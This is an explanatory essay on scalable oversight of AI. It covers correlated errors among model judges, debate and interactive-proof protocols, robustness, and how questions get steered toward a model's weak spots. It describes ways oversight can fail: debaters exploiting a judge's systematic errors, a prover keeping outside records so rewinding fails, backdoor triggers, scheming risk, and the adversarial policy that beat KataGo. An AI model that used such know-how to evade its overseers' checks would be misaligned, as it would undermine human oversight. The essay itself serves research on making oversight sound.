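Newer and stronger models still have this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, judge which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three were worth 1.41 independent votes.

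Bugaud's study tested 17 vision-language models from eight families on about 20,000 questions about photographs. The correlation between models was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, and by a related measure the 17 models were equivalent to 2.86 independent voters. A vote weighted by accuracy scored 86.70%, only 0.41 percentage points more than the best model alone. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

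### Correlated evidence counted as independent

Shared errors also affect how confident an overseer should be when all the labels agree. A single "clear" label is 99 times as likely on a clear pad as on an occupied one. If frames err separately, 99 such labels favour a clear pad over one occupied throughout by a factor of 99⁹⁹. If rain is the only source of error, all 99 labels together favour it by a factor of 99, the same as one label, so an officer who multiplies the factors will be nearly certain the pad is clear when the evidence doesn't justify it.

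Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply this point to AI safety research. They imagine AI agents writing ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). Scheming looks unlikely if the papers are treated as independent evidence. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, the real risk is much higher, even if each paper is correct up to its stated uncertainty.

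The mistake can be large. In an example with invented numbers, the odds of scheming start even, and each of ten papers reports a result that is three times as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000. But there may still be a 10% chance, after all the results are in, that the shared theory is false and the papers therefore tell us nothing. The odds would then still be even if the theory were false, so the overall chance of scheming would be about 5%.

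Bowkis and colleagues trace such correlations to agents that share weights and training data, human reviewers who share biases, and research that shares methods and assumptions. A group of findings can be dependent even if no two of them are correlated, so pairwise averages like φ can miss the dependence. Correlations can also appear suddenly, as they would for the officer on the first wet day after a dry summer.

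Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight protocols have no satisfactory way of combining answers that are uncertain and correlated. Debate breaks a claim down into a deductive argument, which doesn't represent probabilities or correlations, and neither does the aggregator that Li and colleagues define. One could rely on a few key papers instead of hundreds, but then someone has to be trusted to choose them. Safety engineers sometimes map the dependencies between pieces of evidence in a network of probabilities, but this helps only with the dependencies they have thought of. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is conceptual and they report no experiment, but the measured correlations between models make its central assumption hard to dismiss.

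### What diversity buys

Voting can still be useful, because correlation depends on the panel and a designer can choose a more varied one. Hossain and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller, openly available ones. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its worth from 1.88 to 3.83 votes, and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%, because the small models added many mistakes as well as independence. On a second set of questions, where the leading models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for those three.

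More superficial variety helped little. In the same study, errors were as correlated between judges with different prompt styles as between judges with the same style. Training a second copy of a model from a different random starting point added only 0.11 of a vote. Bugaud's method, which gave each family of vision models a single vote, helped somewhat more. It recovered 26% of the questions on which the majority had outvoted the best model, but accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points on a much larger group of easy questions. A tuned version raised overall accuracy from 86.70% to 87.19%.

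A varied panel of models often produces a correct answer that voting fails to select. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. Kohli tested established methods of weighting the votes. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

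In all these comparisons, the models received the same question and the same picture, if there was one. Changing the view could help more, because it can remove the cause of an error. If rain blinds each of two cameras on 1% of landings, independently, it blinds both on one landing in 10,000. Two cameras on the same drone would get wet in the same shower, so the officer would do better to put the second one under a roof. If both cameras feed the same vision model, it may still miss the technician in grey in both films, whereas a thermal camera would pick up body heat. The officer can check how independent two views are by counting the landings on which both fail, but at a rate of one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 landings with known answers to expect three such failures.

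## What proofs about oversight guarantee when the primitive steps are black boxes

So far the officer has been able to see all 99 labels. If the tree were too large for anyone to read through, she would have to rely on someone else's report of the result. Suppose an outside company's AI runs the vision model on each film, applies the agreed rule and sends her only the verdict. She can run the same vision model herself, but only on a few frames per landing. Since 2018, computer scientists have proved several theorems about how much she can learn from so few frames. The theorems take the label on each frame as given and cover only what the company does with the labels.

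### Proofs that hold for every oracle

These theorems model the primitive step as a black-box oracle, a function O that takes a question encoded as bits and returns 0 or 1. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) also requires O to be fixed, so O's answer to a question can't depend on earlier questions. An ordinary image classifier meets this condition, but a tired person or a chatbot that gives a different answer each time meets it only approximately.

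An interactive proof is an exchange in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim. It must be complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound, meaning no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim except with small probability. Classical theorems show that a weak verifier can check very large computations this way. But the best-known proofs of these theorems rewrite each yes-or-no step as a polynomial and evaluate it at values other than 0 and 1. That works for a logical AND, which has a formula, but not for a judgement about a frame, because O has no answer for inputs that don't correspond to any image.

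A result relativises if it holds for any function O. Guan and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) as saying that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Nobody can write human judgement down as a formula, and nobody knows what future models will be able to do, so a theorem that made assumptions about either might not apply. The requirement is less compelling for a vision model whose weights are on file, because a proof system could in principle treat the network as one long calculation and show that it returns "clear" for frame 41. But the proof would have to cover billions of arithmetic operations, and it still wouldn't show that the pad was clear.

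### Trees that defeat a quick check

*How to Avoid Debate* reports a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no relativising interactive proof can cover all computations. The obstacle is a computation whose result depends on every answer. Rule A, under which a landing is unsafe if any frame shows a person, is such a computation when the pad is clear in every frame.

Two films could differ only in frame 41, with the vision model returning "clear" for every frame of the first but "person" for frame 41 of the second. A company with the second film can send exactly the messages that an honest company would send about the first. The officer can tell the difference only if she runs the model on frame 41. If she picks 30 frames at random, she misses it 70% of the time, and further questions to the company don't help. A verdict of "unsafe" is much easier to check, because the company can name the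 frame that shows a person.

Debate avoids this obstacle because an opponent that has studied the film can point the officer to frame 41. In Irving and colleagues' original 2018 theorem, both debaters have unlimited computing power and one is truthful. Real debaters have limited computing power, so an honest one may know that an argument contains a flaw without being able to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

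*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that such a number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but they would have to factor the number to find out which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for very large numbers.

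One remedy, doubly-efficient debate, makes the debaters write out the whole argument down to its primitive steps. The judge then needs to query the oracle only once, as Li and colleagues note, but the debaters' work grows with the size of the full tree.

### A debate in which fragile arguments lose

Li and colleagues proposed a debate protocol that doesn't need an opponent who can find the flaw. Alice defends a claim, and Bob challenges it.

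1. Alice splits the claim into q subquestions and states an answer to each. If her answers don't produce the claimed result under the agreed aggregator, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the subquestions at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation. Alice's answer to it becomes the new claim, and the debaters repeat the process one level down.
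4. After d levels they reach a primitive step. The oracle answers it, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it for the landing, Bob gives each frame a weight of zero or more. If changing all the labels in a set of frames would reverse the verdict, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the frames under this rule.

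Rule B needs at least 50 clear frames. If Alice claims that 66 frames are clear, at least 17 of those labels would have to change to reverse the verdict. Bob can therefore give each of the 66 frames a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. He then picks one of the 66 at random. If Alice's verdict is false, at least 17 of the labels are wrong, so his chance of picking a wrong one is at least 17/66, or about 26%. Li and colleagues use a split of exactly two-thirds, which gives a sensitivity of 4 and a probability of 1/4. In general, the probability of picking a wrong answer is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

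The same calculation gives very different results for other claims:

| Alice's claim | Wrong labels needed for a false verdict | Sensitivity | Chance that one frame exposes a false verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule B, 99 frames clear | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| Rule B, 66 frames clear | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Rule B, 50 frames clear | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Rule A, 99 frames clear | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Rule A, person in frame 41 only | 1 | 1 | 100% |

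If the limit is 4, Alice loses when she claims that 50 frames are clear, even if she is right. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because people should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and fails if a single one is wrong. But it also means that under Rule A Alice can never defend a verdict of "safe", the one the officer most needs to check. Repeatedly halving the film doesn't help, because although it lowers the sensitivity to 2 at each level, reaching single frames takes seven levels, and 2⁷ is 128, which is no better than 99.

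The number of levels matters because Bob has to pick a wrong answer at every one of them. If Alice's original claim is false, a single run exposes her with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, so the debaters need on the order of ρᵈ runs. Suppose the question is whether the pad was clear on most of 99 landings, and Rule B decides each landing too. The tree then has two levels and 9,801 frames. If Alice claims 66 out of 99 at both levels, each run has about a 1 in 15 chance of exposing a false claim, and 68 runs expose it with 99% probability. With ten levels and ρ = 4, the debaters need about a million runs. That is far fewer than the roughly 9 × 10¹⁹ frames in the full tree, but the number of runs still grows exponentially with depth.

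Bob only needs to understand the structure of Alice's argument well enough to calculate the weights. He doesn't have to work out which of her answers is wrong. Honest play is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does. However, Alice must find a split within the limit and know the correct answers to its subquestions.

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do substantially better under the same assumptions. They considered a checker who sees the whole tree and can question Alice freely, but makes only m queries to the oracle. If every aggregator in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the checker can keep its probability of error down to δ only if

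m ≥ (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ.

A single landing shows why. Suppose the vision model really labels 66 frames clear and the officer runs it on m of them. However she chooses them, there is a set of 17 frames for which her chance of checking at least one is at most 17m/66. If only those 17 labels were different, the correct verdict would be the opposite, but she couldn't tell unless she checked one of them.

The bound assumes that the primitive questions are all different. If the 99 frames were copies of one image, one query would settle them all. The bound also assumes that the oracle is a black box, and Li and colleagues conclude that further progress depends on relaxing this assumption. They think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, but they leave open whether a weaker relaxation would help.

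### Prover-estimator debate

Li and colleagues built on prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues had proposed to deal with obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subquestions, and Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to their possible answers. Alice, rather than Bob, then chooses which subquestion to pursue. She picks one on which she thinks his estimate is wrong, and must say whether it is too high or too low. She earns a reward if Bob's estimates at the next level, or the oracle at the bottom, confirm the direction she gave. The available reward grows by a factor of ρ at each level.

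Suppose Alice claims that all 99 frames are clear, and everyone knows that exactly one of these labels is wrong, but not which one. Bob can assign each frame a 1/99 chance of being mislabelled. Whichever frame Alice picks, his estimate will probably be off by only about one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

This protocol also has a condition that rules out fragile arguments. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the result changes with probability at most ρε when each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are correlated. This is fractional block sensitivity in another form. Rule A is only 99-stable because, with the hidden flaw, each label has only a 1/99 chance of being wrong but the verdict of "safe" is certainly wrong.

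An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem incorrect. The hidden flaw shows how that definition differs from one based on the probability of each answer taken by itself. Before anyone checks, each label has a 1/99 chance of being wrong, but if the first 98 turn out to be right, the last is certain to be wrong. The earlier definition considers only small changes in conditional probabilities, so it leaves this case out, while the other includes it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as authors.

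Even with the correction, the guarantee holds only on average over the questions that come up. For any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a strategy that prevents her from gaining much on average by lying. His strategy depends on hers, and she may still get away with a false verdict on a particular landing. In the newer protocol, Bob follows one fixed procedure that works for every claim. The work his estimates require also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts in a question. For a question split into 99 frames, that factor is about 10⁸⁹, so the method is practical only for questions with few parts.

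The theorem about training also has strict conditions. It shows that a prover trained to equilibrium answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that the prover can answer the subquestions and that the splits are stable, each with a probability of at least 1 − ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. With a stability of ρ = 4, a tree of d = 2 levels and a target accuracy of 95% (ε = 0.01), each condition may fail on at most one question in 6,400. If no stable split exists, the protocol rejects the prover's argument even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when they rest on unstable splits.

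### Spot-checking a single prover

Debate depends on a second AI that is willing and able to challenge the first. *How to Avoid Debate* shows how a verifier can check a computation with only one untrusted prover if the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.

For example, suppose the vision model labels 33 frames clear and 66 occupied. To report a clear pad under Rule B, the company has to falsify at least 17 labels. The officer asks for all 99 labels, checks the count and then runs the model on some randomly chosen frames herself. Each draw has a 17% chance of exposing a false label, so 25 independent draws catch the company with 99% probability. If the film had 99 million frames with the same proportions, 25 draws would still be enough.

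Bob is more efficient in the newer debate protocol because he samples only the answers that could matter. Li and colleagues show that ε-robustness guarantees a sensitivity on the order of 1/ε or less, and describe sampling all answers equally as a special case of their method. Their protocol also checks the sensitivity of Alice's stated answers as the debate proceeds. With a single prover, the guarantee applies only if the computation on the oracle's real answers is robust, which the officer may not know in advance. If the vision model labelled 49 frames clear, the company could reverse the verdict with one false label, and 25 draws would probably not include it.

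Counting labels is easy, but in a larger computation the answer to one question may determine which question comes next. The officer then has to check that the prover asked the right questions as well as that it reported the answers correctly. Guan and colleagues deal with this in three steps:

1. The prover fixes a complete record of the computation, including the claimed answer to every oracle query, in an error-correcting code that lets the verifier recover any part of it from a few symbols.
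2. The prover shows that these answers lead to the claimed output. Since the answers are now given, this is an ordinary computation without an oracle, and existing proof methods apply.
3. The verifier picks some of the queries at random, recovers each question and its claimed answer from the record, and puts the questions to the oracle.

If the claimed output is wrong and the computation is ε-robust, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be false. The probability that t random checks miss all of them is then less than (1 − ε)ᵗ.

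The record may be too long to send, so the prover keeps it and the verifier asks for individual symbols. A dishonest prover could then adapt each reply to the earlier questions. One version of the protocol in *How to Avoid Debate* prevents this by having the prover commit to the record cryptographically. Guan and colleagues instead let the verifier rewind the prover. The verifier saves the prover's state just after the prover fixes the record, asks for one symbol, restores the saved state and asks for the next. The prover can't adapt its replies because it has no memory of the other questions.

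Rewinding works only if the verifier controls the machine the prover runs on and the prover has no storage outside the saved state. The officer couldn't rewind an AI running on the company's own computers, and an AI that could write to an outside file could keep a record of her questions after being rewound.

### A judge that sees six pixels

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on a task adapted from a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, in which an honest and a lying debater revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier. The classifier judged the debate by choosing whichever of the two claimed digits it scored higher.

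The 2026 experiment used the same kind of classifier as an oracle and measured how much work it took to check a computation that relied on it. The new classifier recognised the digit from six random pixels 59.4% of the time. For each of 50 images, Guan and colleagues drew between 256 (2⁸) and about 67 million (2²⁶) random sets of six pixels, which they call views. For each view, the oracle returned whether the classifier predicted a given digit. The computation returned "yes" if the classifier predicted that digit for more than half of the views.

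Across all sizes, the verifier made a median of about 76 queries, while running the largest computation directly takes 2²⁶. The number hardly changed with size because it depends on robustness. The median robustness was between 0.30 and 0.32, and with a robustness of 0.31 it takes t = 77 checks to bring 0.69ᵗ below 2⁻⁴¹, the level the researchers set for this part of the protocol. The verifier became faster than the direct computation at about seven million views, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The researchers had prepared the answers in a table in advance, and if every query needed a call to a real model, checking would become worthwhile at much smaller sizes. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation at the largest sizes.

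Guan and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept. They chose the first 50 test images for which the smallest computation accepted the correct digit with a robustness of at least 1/8, so the results don't show that most images would qualify. They drew the views at random, whereas the debaters in 2018 chose pixels to influence the judge. They also assumed that restoring the prover's state required no resources, although a real model would have to copy its state each time.

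A simple majority doesn't need a prover. The verifier could estimate it alone by sampling about as many views, and the officer could do the same under Rule B. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to determine later queries, and these computations did neither. All the runs with an honest prover ended in acceptance, as the theory predicts. The protection against a dishonest prover comes from the proof, not from these runs.

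### Faithful to the oracle

In all these theorems, a result is correct if it follows from the oracle's answers. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) that such proofs treat human judgements as defining what is correct. That may suit questions of value, but the vision model's labels answer a question of fact and can be wrong.

In the digit experiment, the oracle reports what the classifier predicts, so its answers are correct by definition, even though the classifier misclassifies about four in ten views. The verifier learns that the classifier predicts, say, a 5 for most views. The majority prediction matched the true digit in the experiment because Guan and colleagues selected images for which it did. If they had included a 5 that the classifier usually classifies as a 6, by an equally wide margin, the protocol would have confirmed 6 as the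 majority prediction. Its probability of error would still have been less than one in a trillion, because that figure covers only false reports about the classifier.

A relativising proof has to work for every oracle, including one that returns "clear" for every frame. A verdict that follows from that oracle's answers therefore passes the check, just as a verdict based on accurate labels does. Any better proof of the same kind would have this limitation too, so the officer needs separate evidence about the vision model to conclude that the pad was clear.

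Zhang and colleagues model checks that can go wrong, keeping the truth of a claim separate from the verifier's judgement. They use the rate at which a check passes false claims and the rate at which the person carries out the check incorrectly to derive an upper limit on the probability of ever accepting a false claim. Extra checks make accepting a false claim less likely, but each one also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a person carries out each check correctly 99% of the time and a true claim has to pass 25 of them, the guaranteed probability of acceptance is only 78%, even if the AI answers every question adequately.

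Zhang and colleagues treat the error rates in this model as inputs that each application must justify. Their simulations used only language models, so the results don't measure how reliable people are. They add that a model can serve as a checker only if its chance of passing a false claim has a known upper limit, whatever the prover does. The vision model's average accuracy on ordinary landings doesn't provide such a limit, because the prover may choose which frames to present.

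### How much error a robust tree can absorb

Robustness does help when the oracle is sometimes wrong. If the pad is actually clear in 66 of the 99 frames, Rule B returns the correct verdict as long as the vision model mislabels no more than 16 frames. In the formal definition, we can take O to be the truth and the model's labels to be altered answers. If the computation is ε-robust for the true answers and the model is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions it gets, the result is the same as if every answer had been true.

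The model's mistakes reduce the margin that protects the officer against a dishonest prover. If the model wrongly labels 10 of the 66 clear frames as occupied, 56 remain, and the company can reverse the verdict by falsifying 7 labels instead of 17. To catch it with 99% probability, the officer now needs 63 draws instead of 25. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the sensitivity rises to 8, so with a limit of 4 an honest Alice would lose even though her verdict is true and agrees with the model.

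The share of wrong labels that a tree can safely tolerate also shrinks with depth. With 99 landings of 99 labels each and a 66-to-33 split at both levels, 289 wrong labels out of 9,801 can reverse the final answer if 17 fall in each of 17 clear landings. That is 2.9% of the labels, compared with 17% for a single landing. With five such levels, about 0.015% can be enough to reverse the answer. Randomly scattered errors would almost never fall in this pattern, but errors might if they have a common cause or occur on inputs that somebody has selected.

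*How to Avoid Debate* argues that robustness is a natural requirement when the oracle is a person, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer doesn't mean much. It suggests adding redundancy, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority, which works only to the extent that their errors are independent. The officer can also build redundancy into the rule. If anyone who crosses the pad appears in at least ten frames, she could call a landing unsafe when at least five frames are labelled as showing a person. The rule would tolerate four false detections on a clear pad and five missed detections on a crossing. If errors were independent and affected 1% of frames, false alarms would fall from 63% of clean landings under Rule A to about 0.3%. But if rain makes every label on a landing wrong, this rule fails like the others.

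Some steps have no such margin. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda that predates the corrected theorem on prover-estimator debate, expects most practical computations to contain at least one unstable point. Its example is a computation that begins by spelling out what the question means, since one mistake there could spoil everything that follows. The theorems assumed that everyone knows where such points are, which the agenda calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Its open problems include making such computations stable, as error correction does for computers, and stopping a prover from exploiting systematic human errors. In the drone's tree, the company might take "on the pad" to mean inside the painted circle, while the officer means anywhere on the concrete square. The verdict could then be wrong for her question even if every label is correct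 for the company's, no matter how many frames she checks.

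## Why questions reach a primitive step where it is weakest

A robust tree returns the right answer as long as the model at the bottom is wrong on only a small share of the questions it gets. An accuracy test measures the model's error rate on questions that a tester picked, which can be very different from its error rate on the questions the tree sends. The natural distribution of a primitive step is the range of inputs on which developers trained or tested it, and the induced distribution is the range of inputs that the tree sends to it.

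### How a rare mistake becomes a common one

In the earlier example, the vision model was wrong on one frame in 1,000, and half of its errors were crouching technicians in grey, whom it always missed. Such frames made up 0.05% of the test, but suppose they make up 20% of the tree's calls to the model. The model gets all of them wrong, along with about 0.05% of the others, so the same model's error rate in use is about 20%, or 200 times its rate in the test.

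This can happen without anyone planning it. To save computing time, the officer might have a simple program compare each frame with a picture of the empty pad. The program settles the obvious frames and passes only the doubtful ones to the vision model. If it settles 99.75% of frames, and every frame showing a crouching technician is among the other 0.25%, those frames make up 20% of what the vision model receives.

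Searching has a similar effect. Suppose a planning program searches for a moment to land on a busy pad that is clear only one moment in 1,000. The vision model labels 99.9% of frames correctly, whether or not they show a person. Out of a million moments, 1,000 are clear, and the model labels 999 of those "clear". It also labels 999 of the 999,000 occupied moments "clear". A program that picks a moment labelled "clear" will therefore pick one when the pad is occupied half the time.

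Debaters can reach the weak spots more directly, because training rewards any argument that wins a favourable verdict. If the judge misreads certain frames, debaters who bring up those frames win more often, and training reinforces the habit whether or not it involves anything like an intention to deceive.

If the tree sends the model each kind of input at most c times as often as it occurs in the test, the error rate in use is at most c times the test error rate. For the crouching technicians c is 400, so a test error rate of 0.1% gives an upper bound of 40% on the error rate in use. At c = 1,000 the bound is 100%, which rules nothing out.

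### A debater who may overrule the judge

UK AISI's alignment team made this argument about human judges in 2025. In their model, a computation M puts questions to a human H, whose answers may vary. M must be safe given H's actual answers, so if H is systematically wrong about some questions, M must rely on other questions. The team thought this was a demanding requirement, so they started instead from a computation that would be safe if H made only random errors, and looked for a debate protocol that could handle the systematic ones. They assumed that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones.

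In the protocol, Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of the questions drawn from μ. Whenever a marked question reaches H, Bob can replace H's answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, then in equilibrium Alice can win if and only if her claim has an argument that is robust to an ε share of errors. With limited computing power, Bob can use only sets of errors that he can describe efficiently. The team suspected that a useful guarantee would still hold under this restriction but wasn't confident.

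Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so the team proposed saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking the copy whether to overrule a given question. Restoring the copy after each question keeps its answers consistent, much as rewinding does for a single prover. One can check that the copy doesn't overrule too often by testing it on questions sampled from μ. However, the copy has to work out a great deal before anyone knows which questions the debate will reach.

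How much Alice can prove depends on the choice of μ, which the team left open. If μ covers all 99,000 frames from a day of a thousand landings and ε is 0.1%, Bob may overrule 99 frames, the number in one landing. He can overrule every frame of the disputed landing, and then Alice can't defend any verdict about it.

If μ covers only the 99 frames of the disputed landing and ε is 5%, Bob may overrule the model on four frames. If the model labels 66 frames clear, Alice can then defend the claim that the pad is clear under Rule B, because Bob would have to change 17 labels. This assumes that the model is wrong on at most 5% of the frames the tree sends. If it could be wrong on 20% of them, Bob must be allowed to overrule 19, and Alice loses because he needs only 17.

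A commenter on the proposal described an extreme version of the first problem. Suppose the oracle can tell whether any computer program will ever stop, and Alice claims that one program will. Bob can overrule every answer relevant to that program, because the questions relevant to it are a tiny share of all the questions one could ask about programs.

The induced distribution has the advantage that people can always observe it in the trained debaters' behaviour, whereas they may not know the natural one. But people can know which questions come up without knowing how many of the answers are wrong. A reader asked how experiments could establish ε when many of the questions people would want to put to H have no correct answers to compare with.

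The reply offered two options. If μ is known, larger teams with more expertise and time can re-examine some of the questions, which gives at least a partial estimate. Otherwise, developers can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. The reply conceded that this second option wasn't great, and it limits the protocol's caution to whatever still lets the system make progress. The first option suits the vision model well, since a person can look at a sample of frames and see who is on the pad. But the induced distribution changes whenever the debaters are retrained, so the officer would have to keep drawing new samples.

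### Questions too simple to hold an attack

Christiano had earlier tried to prevent the problem by making the primitive questions very simple. He calls an input an attack if it causes an agent to stop cooperating with its user. For example, a clever argument might persuade a helper to sabotage the group, and it would also persuade ten copies of that helper. He uses "security amplification" to mean combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

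He measures the complexity of a question by how unlikely it is to come up at random. Imagine a well-meaning person who picks questions by a mixture of methods. One method is to pick a random question and then take a random subquestion that would arise in answering it. If this process produces the question Q with probability p(Q), the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log p(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question with a probability of one in 1,000 has a complexity of about 10 bits. A distribution of questions η also has a complexity, which is the largest value of log(η(Q)/p(Q)). Informally, this is the logarithm of the number of random questions one would have to draw from p to get a question from η. If p is the distribution of test frames, the tree that sends crouching technicians 400 times as often as they appear in p has a complexity of only 8.6 bits.

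Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k⁰ the complexity at which questions become too simple to split further. Christiano hoped that k⁰ is smaller than kᴬ. If so, a group could split every question of complexity kᴬ or more into pieces below kᴬ, and no piece would be complex enough to contain an attack. The simplest attack on the group would therefore be more complex than the simplest attack on one person. By building groups out of groups, one could keep raising the complexity an attack needs until no attack was feasible.

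Subquestions tend to be simpler than the questions that lead to them because they can arise in many ways. Someone may ask when an event happened to find out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. The subquestion is therefore more likely to be asked than either of the questions that led to it. Christiano estimates that if each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion has to leave out roughly 5 bits of information about the question that led to it.

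Christiano then asked how simple a question has to be before it is safe for a thoughtful person who knows about the risks. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would not include an attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits). He didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. He thought people could test the 10⁸ figure. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds during working hours produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million, and searching deliberately might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. The 10⁸ and 10³⁰ figures are intuitions about people, and Christiano was sure that a better definition of complexity would replace his.

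### The same hopes for an image model

For the vision model, an attack can mean any input it reliably mislabels. This is broader than Christiano's definition, since failing to detect a technician isn't turning against anyone.

The argument needs primitive questions to be simple, but a question about a photograph is complex. A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Even if only the last bit of each value is random camera noise, any particular frame has a complexity of more than 150,000 bits, and Christiano was already worried at 100 bits. Most of this detail is irrelevant to whether someone is on the pad, but the model processes all of it, and many adversarial examples consist of changes too small for people to notice.

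Simple questions would also have to be free of attacks. Crouching technicians appear in one test frame in 2,000, so they are an 11-bit attack. A jacket pattern that turned up by chance on one landing in a million would be an attack of about 20 bits. Both are well below the 27 bits that Christiano considered fairly safe for a careful person. A large random search is worth doing because about 50,000 of 10⁸ ordinary frames would show a crouching technician. Such a search is far less useful against a backdoor whose trigger never occurs by chance.

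The officer could try to restore the argument by splitting frames into small patches. A patch with fewer than 10⁸ possibilities can be a single full-colour pixel or a five-by-five square of pure black and white pixels, which has about 34 million possible patterns. A computer could run through all of them, but a person can't tell whether 25 black and white dots belong to a technician or a shadow, so there would be no correct labels to compare with the model's. Whatever combines the patches would then have to recognise people, and if that is another network, its input is the whole picture again.

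A judge can have a vast range of possible inputs even when each input is small. The digit classifier in Irving and colleagues' debate experiment received only six pixels, but there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose six of an image's 784 pixels and assign each a grey level.

Christiano noted that security amplification removes only the weaknesses that come from the human. A model that learns to imitate a secure group can pick up new weaknesses in training, which need a separate remedy. He also considered limiting how far a search may depart from ordinary behaviour, which would keep c small. He thought this might help but that the weaknesses would still need to be fixed, because a competitive system has to be able to search for the options that score best.

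### A superhuman program with a blind spot

The game of Go provides unusually good evidence of what such a search can find. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, uses a neural network to estimate which moves in a position are good and who will win. A tree search tries out sequences of moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and combines the results. The network's estimate is therefore an opaque primitive step. The number of visits measures how much of the tree KataGo searches before each move. Even without search, the 2022 network played about as well as one of Europe's 100 best players.

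In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the weights. The first version won by exploiting the way KataGo ended its games. After the researchers blocked that, a second version exploited the fact that KataGo treats large groups of its own stones as safe when they form a closed ring and are about to be captured. Trained with 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, this version won all 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without search.

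The attacker is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. In the games the attacker won, KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game, and often until one move before it lost the ring of stones. Its high confidence therefore gave no warning that it was facing positions it judged poorly.

More search reduced the attacker's success only slowly. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which already makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, in 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. A deep enough search can reach the capture itself, but until then the network makes much the same mistake about each position, so extra visits do little to correct it.

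A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and learned to use the same attack without a computer. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it a head start of nine stones. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, one of the strongest players in the world, had a head start of two stones when he beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026, apparently without a trick of this kind. The attacker also won 6.1% of its games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo, without training against either. A panel of Go programs would therefore share at least some of the weakness.

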